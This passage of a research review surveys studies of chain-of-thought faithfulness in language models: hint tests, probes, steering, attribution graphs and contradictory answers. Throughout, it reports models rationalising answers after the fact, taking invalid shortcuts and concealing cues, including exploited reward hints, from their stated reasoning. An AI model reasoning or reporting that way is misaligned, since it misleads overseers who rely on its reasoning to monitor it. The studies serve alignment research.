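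Edits written by people or other models raise a further problem, because the new text may be unlike anything the model would have written. Macar and colleagues found that such edits had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks. They prefer resampling, in which the model continues from a chosen point many times and the researchers compare where the continuations lead. To change a step, they select a continuation in which the model itself wrote the kind of step they want. A small effect is then more convincing evidence that the step matters little. For instance, in staged scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little influence on whether it did.

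It is hard to tell which tests work because nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes editing a model's stored knowledge so that researchers know in advance which explanation is faithful. If a model denies that Rihanna is a researcher because it has stored that she is a singer, an explanation based on her album sales is unfaithful, and a good measure should rank it below the faithful one. Some measures fail this kind of check. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tested its own measures on two models expected to differ in faithfulness, and a measure based on blocking the model's attention to parts of the text ranked the two models in the wrong order.

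### Dependence between steps

Most of these tests look only at the answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, also measured how much each step depends on earlier ones. A language model first maps which earlier steps logically support each later step and the answer. The researchers then hide different sets of earlier steps and measure how much the tested model's predictions change. Adding up these changes gives the total dependence in a chain, D, and two scores:

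unfaithfulness = (dependence on steps outside the logical support) / D

inefficiency = (dependence found in steps that do not lead to the answer) / D

If D is 10 and 2 of that comes from steps that offer no logical support, unfaithfulness is 20%. If 3 of the 10 belongs to side branches that never reach the answer, inefficiency is 30%. These percentages are shares of dependence within a chain, so they can't be compared with RFEval's share of failed cases.

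The study tested five models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts. The figures below are for Qwen3-30B. The third row comes from an experiment related to hint tests. The prompt in that experiment included the model's own earlier answer, a statement that an expert had approved it and an instruction not to mention this.

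| | MATH | Omni-MATH-2 | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness, whole chain | 17.7% | 19.7% | 26.0% |
| Unfaithfulness, answer only | 3.1% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| The same, with a hidden hint | 5.0% | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| Inefficiency | 35.6% | 30.7% | 55.3% |

The score for the answer rose when the prompt contained the hidden hint, as it should. The score for the whole chain rose when the prompt instead contained an outline of the intermediate steps. This increase was clearest on the questions that combine facts, where the score went from 26.0% to 32.8%. Answers with higher unfaithfulness were also more uncertain, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets, but they were not consistently more likely to be wrong.

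When Liu and colleagues removed the side branches and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. The side branches therefore mattered little for accuracy, though a branch in which a model tries a method and abandons it may still have influenced the steps the model wrote next.

The scores can miss knowledge bias. Every comparison hides only earlier steps and leaves the question visible. If a model answers from the question and its memory alone, its answer doesn't depend on any step, so the score has almost no dependence to divide up. A low unfaithfulness score therefore doesn't rule out that the model knew the answer from the start. The scores also rely on the language model that maps the logical support.

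### How training leads models to skip their steps

To find out how a model comes to ignore its steps, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic with a single written step. A typical example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, like hours on a clock, so −1 becomes 96. The model receives the first expression and has to write the other two.

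Wang and colleagues define faithfulness in two ways. The observational definition requires both the step and the answer to match the correct chain. A model can meet this definition without using the step, by working out the answer directly. Under the interventional definition, researchers change the step and check whether the answer changes to match. If they replace 18 with 30, a model that reasons stepwise will answer 30 − 19 = 11, while one that skips the step will still answer 96. This definition counts a model as faithful only if it reasons stepwise and wrote the right step to begin with.

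An unchanged answer is much better evidence here than in a large model, because the task has only one step and the model has little chance to repair it.

Some training examples had a random error in a number in the question, and others had one in the written step, but the final answer was always correct for the original question. The more often the step is wrong, the more a model gains by ignoring it and computing the answer from the question.

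When the steps contained few errors, the models learned to reason stepwise. They did so even when the data had no errors, although skipping the step would have predicted the answer equally well. Above a critical error rate, which depended on how many questions were corrupted, they switched sharply to skipping the step. Wang and colleagues attribute the preference for stepwise reasoning to simplicity, since getting from 18 − 19 to 96 takes one operation and getting there from the question takes two. They tested this explanation with longer questions that needed three operations, and the models tolerated more errors in the steps before switching.

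The length of training mattered too. When 1% of questions and 10% of steps contained errors, a model first learned the format and then reasoned stepwise. It then entered a mixed phase, in which it spread its probability almost evenly over all possible answers if the step contradicted the question, as though it had detected the conflict but could not resolve it. Finally, it learned to skip the step. When 10% of both contained errors, training ended in the mixed phase. When 10% of questions but 1% of steps contained errors, the model kept reasoning stepwise.

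Wang and colleagues also suggest that shortcuts, such as a multiplication by zero that gives away the answer, encourage skipping. The evidence for this is unclear. According to their text, answers to shortcut questions change more often after an intervention, which would mean less skipping, but their figure caption describes the reverse.

These transformers have three layers and write one step, and the study did not include reinforcement learning, which produces today's reasoning models. Han and colleagues provide some evidence on its effect by comparing the same models at different stages of training. MiMo-7B passed RFEval in 60.1% of cases after learning from written examples and in 46.3% after additional reinforcement learning. For Olmo-3-7B, the rate fell from 61.4% to 50.9%. Reinforcement learning without the written examples left MiMo-7B at 58.7%, close to the untuned model's 59.3%,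 so reinforcement learning does not always lower the rate much.

Han and colleagues attribute the decline to rewards that depend on the format and the final answer, not on whether the steps lead to that answer. DeepSeek-R1's main rewards were of this kind. But rewarding correct answers should also teach a model to catch errors, and RFEval counts it as a failure when a model openly rejects the planted argument and returns to its original answer. The decline could therefore partly reflect better error checking. Measuring how much would require counting open and silent corrections at each stage of training.

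## Answers reached by a route the steps do not show

Intervention tests rely on text that the model would not normally have written. Ordinary chains can also show that an answer did not come from the written steps, for instance when a model argues for contradictory answers to two versions of a question. Researchers have looked inside models to trace the computation behind an answer and to find out how early they can read the answer from the activations.

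### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin and colleagues asked models questions such as "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and, in a separate conversation, the same question with the two places swapped. The correct answer to one question must be yes and to the other no. The 2026 version of the study uses 4,834 such pairs about places, books, films, songs, historical figures and news articles. The researchers chose fairly obscure items with clearly different values and used a language model to filter out ambiguous questions. Each model then answered every question ten times, writing a chain of thought each time.

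A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

- accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points, which means that at least 15 of the 20 answers are the same;
- across all questions of that type, such as those asking which of two books is longer, the model's answers lean at least 5 points towards yes or towards no, although exactly half the correct answers are yes;
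- the question with the lower accuracy is one whose correct answer goes against that lean.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, said 8 times out of 10 that Mérida was smaller than Pavlohrad, and 9 times out of 10 that Pavlohrad was smaller than Mérida. Its accuracy on the two questions differs by 70 points, whichever city is smaller. The model used a narrow definition of Mérida, the "city proper", more often when arguing that Mérida was smaller.

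| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, and the rates fell mainly because the later version filters ambiguous questions more strictly. Some ambiguity remains. For example, Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida's area as about 27 km², while English Wikipedia gives about 59 km². Two annotators who checked 200 of the final pairs judged 2.0% and 1.5% ambiguous. That much ambiguity is too little to explain GPT-4o-mini's rate, but it exceeds the rates for DeepSeek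 R1 (about 18 pairs) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the smaller thinking budget (two pairs).

Reasoning seems to help, since DeepSeek R1's rate of unfaithful pairs is less than a third of DeepSeek V3's. However, GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, matched R1. Claude's rate is very low partly because it sometimes declines to answer. With 1,024 thinking tokens, it gave at least one response without a clear yes or no on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with 64,000 tokens. About 80% of the pairs that were unfaithful at the larger budget had at least one such response at the smaller budget. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, where more reasoning turned refusals into wrong answers.

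### Rationalisation or inconsistent recall

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret most of these contradictions as post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model leans towards an answer and then writes steps that support it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking answered yes in all 25 attempts when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 attempts when asked the reverse. It consistently gave the correct year for *Taal*, 1999, but placed the other film before or after it, depending on which date would make the answer yes. When asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model gave 1987, 2008 and 2013 in different attempts, so it evidently had no reliable date for the film.

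Alternatively, the wording of a question may affect which date the model recalls, and that date may then determine the answer. The chain would be based on a wrong date, but it would still describe how the model reached its answer.

Some pairs are hard to explain this way because the model changed its argument but not its facts. When comparing two Californian ZIP codes, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes argued that the numbers rise from west to east, but when the question was reversed, it sometimes argued that they rise from east to west. Across the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs showed this kind of change. That figure is rough because it comes from an automatic classifier that agreed with human annotators on this category only slightly better than chance.

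Other contradictions involve no rationalisation. In 93.7% of the unfaithful pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, the model reasoned the same way about both questions but failed to reverse its final answer, so one of its answers contradicted its steps. In Wan and colleagues' terms, the lean affects how the model uses its chain to reach an answer.

By definition, unfaithful pairs must fit the lean, so they aren't independent evidence that the lean causes the contradictions. To get such evidence, Arcuschin and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from the prompt, before any reasoning. A linear probe predicts something from a weighted sum of a model's activations, in this case how often the model would say yes to questions of a given type. On types of fact left out of its training, the best probe accounted for about 67% of the variation in the rate of yes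 answers.

The model's activations therefore carry information about the lean before the chain starts. But this was the best result from many layers and positions, and the probe predicts the model's tendency on a type of question, not its answer to a particular one. The study did not test whether changing these activations would change the answers.

Forcing models to choose between yes and no explains only some of the problem. When the models could also answer "N/A", the rate fell from 7.4% to 4.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only from 13.5% to 12.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and it rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking.

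### Guesses presented as proofs

In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer and claim to have justified it when it has not. One problem from the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard exam for undergraduates, asks for which positive integers *n* the equation

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive integers *a*, *b* and *c*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 14 on the left, and saw that c = 2 did not work. It then stated that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the chain contains no such examination.

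Arcuschin and colleagues call this an unfaithful illogical shortcut. They looked for them in correct solutions to 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess. A language model identified the steps each argument depended on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether it contained an obviously invalid deduction and whether this was acknowledged in the solution. The researchers then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

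They confirmed shortcuts in 18.8% of the correct solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and in 4.4% with thinking. The rates were 3.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 1.2% for DeepSeek R1. The paper reports 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for the reasoning model QwQ, but it appears to divide each model's count by the other model's number of correct solutions. The counts in the text imply about 24% for Qwen 72B (10 of 41) and 0.9% for QwQ (1 of 115). In all three families, the reasoning model had a lower rate of confirmed shortcuts.

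Memorised solutions do not seem to explain every case, because 14 confirmed cases came from the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' stated training cutoffs. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet retried the problems on which it had taken shortcuts, 17 of its 26 new solutions again contained a shortcut, but only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer.

It is less clear whether the models can tell that these steps are invalid. When Claude graded its own work in a new conversation, it found a clearly illogical step in all 13 solutions with confirmed shortcuts. But it also found one in 40 of its 56 other correct solutions, so the result for the 13 is weak evidence that it recognised the particular fault.

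The chain in the Putnam example is invalid, and it is also unfaithful because it refers to an examination that it doesn't contain. We can't tell from the text whether the model guessed from one failed case or did some computation that it didn't write down.

### Errors that disappear

Models sometimes also correct errors silently in chains that nobody has edited. In one grade-school problem, Wayne has a 4-minute drive to a theatre, and Bernadette has a 16-minute drive and wants to arrive 5 minutes before him. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote that Bernadette must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives. In the next step it got 9 minutes again, but then wrote that she must leave 21 minutes before he arrives. It correctly concluded that she should leave 17 minutes before he does, without ever saying that the earlier claim was wrong.

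Barez and colleagues cite Arcuschin and colleagues for their claim that silent corrections are frequent, but the latest version of that study does not support it. In unedited solutions from five non-reasoning models, Arcuschin and colleagues flagged silent corrections in at most 0.12% of correct answers to grade-school problems and 2.1% of correct answers to harder ones. They report this as a negative result, having found no evidence of such errors beyond likely cases of memorised test questions. Silent corrections were much more common in Han and colleagues' tests, but in those tests the researchers had planted the errors.

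A model can also correct an error silently by going back to the question, which is still in the prompt, and calculating the next step properly, as Claude may have done with Bernadette's drive. The answer then comes from the later steps, and the chain's only fault is that it leaves the bad step uncorrected. A right answer that no later step could have produced is more worrying. In both cases, a reader can find the inconsistency without access to the model's activations.

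### Shortcuts and attribution graphs

A model can reach an answer by a route that its written steps do not show. For example, when asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, a model can recall the distributor and then its founder, or it can go straight from the film to the founder because its weights associate the two names. In either case, it can write a chain of thought that names the distributor.

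Pan and colleagues describe work that distinguishes these routes by looking in the model's activations for the item that links the two facts, here the distributor. A representation of this item forms when the model actually combines the facts without writing anything down, but not when the question allows a shortcut. When researchers removed questions with direct shortcuts, performance fell by a factor of nearly three. Because this research covers only answers given without a chain of thought, it shows that models have such shortcuts available but not how often they use them while writing one.

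An attribution graph traces in more detail how a model reaches its answer to a single prompt. Researchers first train a simplified substitute for parts of the network. The substitute breaks the network's activations into features, which are patterns that tend to be active for something recognisable, such as numbers that end in 9. Researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the largest contributions as arrows. To test the graph, they can suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as expected. Because the substitute only approximates the model, a graph can miss part of the computation.

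Barez and colleagues describe two cases in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues used this method, both from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by parallel routes. Some features worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while others calculated the sum more exactly. A rough total in the nineties and a last digit of 5, from 6 + 9, together give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding column by column and carrying the 1.

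The model gave this description after answering, so it wasn't a chain of thought that could have helped with the sum. The case shows that a model's account of its own arithmetic can come from what people usually write about addition. It does not show that a model would ignore the carrying step if it wrote that step out before answering.

In the other case, the model did write steps before its answer. The prompt asked a trigonometry question whose last step was to multiply a cosine by 5, and it suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4, but the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested 4 to get 0.8. A reader would see only a calculation from the cosine to the answer. Few published examples show rationalisation so directly, but this one needed an answer planted in the prompt, and a graph of one prompt can't show how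 often models do this.

### Reading the answer before the chain

Probes take much less computation than attribution graphs, so researchers can apply them to thousands of questions. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, behaviour was socially acceptable, a statement about sport was plausible, or a conclusion followed from its premises.

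The probe uses the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the chain. Cox and colleagues calculated a direction from 500 training questions in the same way as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for validity:

w = mean activation before chains ending in "yes" − mean activation before chains ending in "no"

They then measured how closely the activations for new questions aligned with *w*. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" aligns better with *w* than a randomly chosen question it will answer "no". An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for the two largest models.

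| Task | Gemma 2 9B: accuracy without → with a chain | AUC | Qwen 2.5 7B: accuracy without → with a chain | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% → 87.8% | 0.999 | 75.2% → 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Social behaviour | 89.8% → 88.6% | 0.996 | 87.0% → 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Sport | 77.8% → 89.0% | 0.956 | 79.6% → 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Logic | 65.4% → 89.6% | 0.878 | 78.4% → 88.6% | 0.778 |

The final answer was hardest to predict in logic, where chains helped most overall. But chains could also help where the answer was easy to predict. On anachronisms, a chain raised Qwen's accuracy by almost 12 points, even though the probe predicted the model's final answer almost perfectly before the chain began.

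Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first token of reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. The predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the chain and recovered by the end. The early and late predictions agreed in more than 80% of cases.

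### Easy recall and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of easy and hard questions. It studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam that mostly tests recall, and the harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. All were multiple choice with four options.

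Boppana and colleagues used three methods to predict the model's final answer at many points in each chain. The first was a probe that read the activations up to that point. Probes that read one token at a time performed near chance, so the researchers used one that learned which tokens to give more weight. The second was forced answering, in which they cut off the chain and made the model choose at once. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text up to that point and output the answer the text pointed to, or "N/A" if the text did not yet point to one.

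On easier questions, the probe and forced answering were already highly accurate at the start of the chain, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On harder questions, all three started near chance and improved together. To measure this difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over each 5% of the chain. The average difference between the two rates is near zero when the text and the activations progress together.

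| Model | Easier questions (MMLU-Redux) | Harder questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe was less accurate at the start of the chain, and it was near chance there in the version with 1.5 billion parameters. Boppana and colleagues think larger models probably have more of the relevant knowledge in their weights, so they need less reasoning to answer the same question.

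A chain of thought is called performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if still deciding. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A probe gave the final answer more than 90% confidence from the beginning, and that confidence never changed.

Part of the gap is unavoidable, however, because a text that covers four options in turn can't give its conclusion in the first sentence, and the monitor had instructions to say "N/A" until the text pointed to an answer. This delay in presentation misleads a reader who takes the chain as a record of when the model became confident, but the facts listed under each option may still be the reasons for the choice.

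### Prediction and decision

A probe may be able to predict a model's answer before that answer is fixed, just as someone who knows a shopper's habits can predict what they will buy even though the shopper may still compare prices and change their mind. Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes probably detect general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored decision to answer no. If a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw activates that concept, the chain of thought may still properly check whether the sentence is plausible by recalling which sport Messi plays.

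Such checks sometimes overturn a confident first answer. One MMLU-Redux question asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38, the reasoning text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. In Dang and colleagues' letter-counting test, the same model's reasoning often replaced a wrong first guess with the right answer, so in many cases the first guess cannot have determined the final answer.

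Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These made up 4.5% of the steps in most chains but only 2.0% in chains where the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and stayed there. Words such as "wait" therefore tend to reflect real uncertainty, at least at the level of whole chains. The order in which the text and the activations changed varied between models and question sets. The high-confidence group excludes chains whose confidence later fell, so it can't be used to measure how often a confident start is reversed.

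If the remaining steps in a chain don't affect the answer, stopping early should not reduce accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the remaining text made no difference to the result, but the small loss suggests that later steps occasionally corrected a wrong answer that the probe had predicted confidently.

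Cox and colleagues replaced the models' chains to test whether the models would keep their early answers. When an ellipsis replaced the chain, the answer changed no more than 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed the steps. When the replacement chain argued for the wrong answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time on anachronisms, the task on which the probes were almost perfect. On that task, the early answer behaved like a default rather than a final decision, and the model kept it unless the text gave it a reason to change.

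In the opposite experiment, Cox and colleagues changed the early signal by adding the direction *w* to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote its own chain. This changed answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, so the signal influences the answer as well as predicting it. The chains often changed to match the new answers. For example, a steered model justified its new answer to a sports question by stating that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

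Esakkiraja and colleagues steered decisions about tools in the same way. The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction, while a direction taken from an unrelated task changed none. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen3-4B's changes towards using a tool. In 53 of them, the chain of thought contained invented facts, settings or user wishes that supported the call.

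These experiments show that models can write reasons for a choice imposed on them. They are weaker evidence that models normally decide before they reason. In both studies the steering continued while the model wrote its chain and its answer, so it may have affected the answer directly as well as through the chain. Cox and colleagues say that stopping the steering before the answer would help to separate the two effects. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried, although they could partly predict its answers. That failure is hard to interpret because a direction that predicts well may not be the best one for steering. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) makes this point in a study of activations that predict whether an answer will be correct.

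Esakkiraja and colleagues' results suggest that the chain of thought affects the model's decision. On one benchmark, the strongest push towards using a tool changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it did not. If the decision were final before the chain began, reasoning should have made no difference. The longer output also exposed the model to the push for more tokens, which could account for some of the gap. But the early leaning may have had much of its effect by influencing the reasoning steps that the model then relied on.

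## Whether models disclose what influenced their answers

When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered a model towards using a tool, they knew what had changed its decision and could compare that with the reasons in its chain of thought. A hint test makes the same comparison without access to the model's activations. Researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as an expert's opinion about the answer. If the model follows the cue, they check whether its chain of thought mentions it.

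### How a hint test works

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, illustrate the test with a question about which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. A model correctly answered "Mississippian". When they asked again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model gave that answer instead.

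A judge, usually another language model, reads each chain that led to a switched answer and decides whether it acknowledges the cue. The test excludes questions on which the answer stayed the same, because the cue may have had no effect there. One chain acknowledged the cue by saying that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that the model should respect the professor's choice. Another chain did not acknowledge it and stated only that the Hohokam built temple mounds and grew maize and squash.

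Suppose a model answers 100 questions, then answers them again, each with a cue pointing to an option it did not choose the first time. It switches to the cued option on 32 questions and mentions the cue in its chain of thought on 12 of those. The disclosure rate is 12/32, or 37.5%.

Some of the 32 switches may be due to chance, since models do not always give the same answer twice. To estimate how many, the researchers can repeat the questions without a cue and count how often the model switches to the option the cue would have named. If it does so on 4 questions, the cue probably caused only 28 of the 32 switches. The corrected rate is then between 29% (8/28), if the model mentioned the cue in all 4 chance switches, and 43% (12/28), if it mentioned the cue in none of them.

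Chua and Evans found that models switched 1% to 5% of their answers without a cue, while reasoning models switched about 10% to 30% with one. Chance therefore explains the largest share of switches when the cue is weakest.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, correct for chance differently. They take the share of all questions on which the model silently follows the cue and subtract the share on which it picks the same option without a cue. In the invented example, that is 20% − 4%, or 16 percentage points. This measures how common hidden influence is, whereas the disclosure rate measures how much of the influence stays hidden.

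How often a model follows a cue can differ a good deal from how often it discloses the cue. Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models on hard science questions that each model could usually answer. With a simple cue, the excess rate of following it without disclosure ranged from 3 points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed the cue most often but was about average at disclosing it, while GPT-5.5 disclosed it least often despite following it only moderately often.

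### The first results

The test comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. In one version, described by Barez and colleagues, the correct option was in the same position in every example question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question too, but never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought. When the biases pointed to wrong answers, the models wrote detailed arguments for those answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 points.

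Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

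Chen and colleagues also tried further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Disclosure improved modestly and then levelled off. When the training instead taught models to exploit hints to earn reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Dhoot and colleagues followed one model family, OLMo-3, through four stages of training. After learning from written examples, the model followed cues more often than at any other stage, but it was also most open about them. It often worked out the right answer, noticed that the cue pointed to a different one, and wrote that it was following the cue anyway. After the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between pairs of responses, it followed fewer cues but disclosed a smaller share of them. It often argued for the cued answer as if it had reached that answer independently. Reinforcement learning then reduced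 cue-following further but did not restore the earlier openness. The study tested only one model family on 100 questions, so other training methods may have different effects.

### Which cues models mention

Chua and Evans compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. When a professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. To count, a chain of thought had to describe how the cue affected the answer, not just repeat the professor's opinion. The table shows the share of switched answers for which each model did this.

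| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the cued option, as in the examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the cued option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it earlier | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

A model that mentions everything in its prompt would score well on this measure even if it could not tell which cues had affected it, so Chua and Evans also counted false reports of influence. The reasoning models still did better than the ordinary ones, and better than random reporting, except on the inserted answer and the follow-up question "Are you sure?". Almost no chains of thought mentioned the effect of that question.

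The difference may come from training. Developers usually train ordinary models with a reward model that scores the whole response, including the steps. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a reward model to score pairs of chains that reached the same answer. Excluding ties, GPT-4o scored the chain that omitted the cue higher in 63% to 71% of comparisons. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers used. Asking the ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning made no significant difference.

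Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using Chen and colleagues' six kinds of hint and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 10,276 switched answers, excluding those caused by reordering the options, and found disclosure in 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained little of the variation (R² = 0.07).

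These rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues', perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. The models most often disclosed a hint that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4% of cases), and least often disclosed a supposed earlier answer of their own (35.5%). Chua and Evans also found very low rates for an inserted earlier answer, so models seem especially unlikely to report that they are sticking to an answer they appear to have given before.

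Disclosure may also depend on whether the cue agrees with the model's own reasoning. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often with helpful hints, so they affected its reasoning even though it rarely mentioned them. This is probably because a wrong hint contradicts the solution and needs discussion, while a right one only makes the model more confident.

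### Mentioned in the reasoning but not in the answer

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and a final response to the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where the 12 models had followed a misleading hint and searched each text for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
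| Chain and response | 32.4% |
| Chain only | 55.4% |
| Response only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely. Such words appeared in GPT-OSS-120B's chains in 93.0% of its 819 cases, but never in its responses. For Qwen3.5-27B, they appeared only in the chain in 19.6% of cases.

Anyone who sees only the response will therefore miss much of what the model discloses in the chain. But the table does not show that models deliberately hide the hint. The questions asked for one option, so a short response may leave out nearly all the reasoning, and a long chain is more likely to contain any given word. Some of the search words are also common in ordinary reasoning. For example, "consistent" counts as a reference to the model's earlier answer, but the model may only be saying that a result is consistent with a formula.

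In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), 11 models given an ordinary prompt mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This figure is hard to compare with the other rates because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to disclose. When asked directly afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models answered yes in 99.4% of trials.

Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. However, the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have first noticed the hint when the second question told it to look. When told in advance to look for hints and report them, models mentioned every real one, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of control trials that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points. An admission made on request is therefore poor evidence of what affected the original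 answer.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that a chain can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A chain has to leave something out because it is a single sequence of text, while the model's computation follows many paths at once. A chain that never mentions the hint may still correctly describe other causes of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava call such a chain incomplete, and argue that hint tests wrongly count it as unfaithful. The tests can also pass a chain that mentions a hint when the hint had little effect on the answer.

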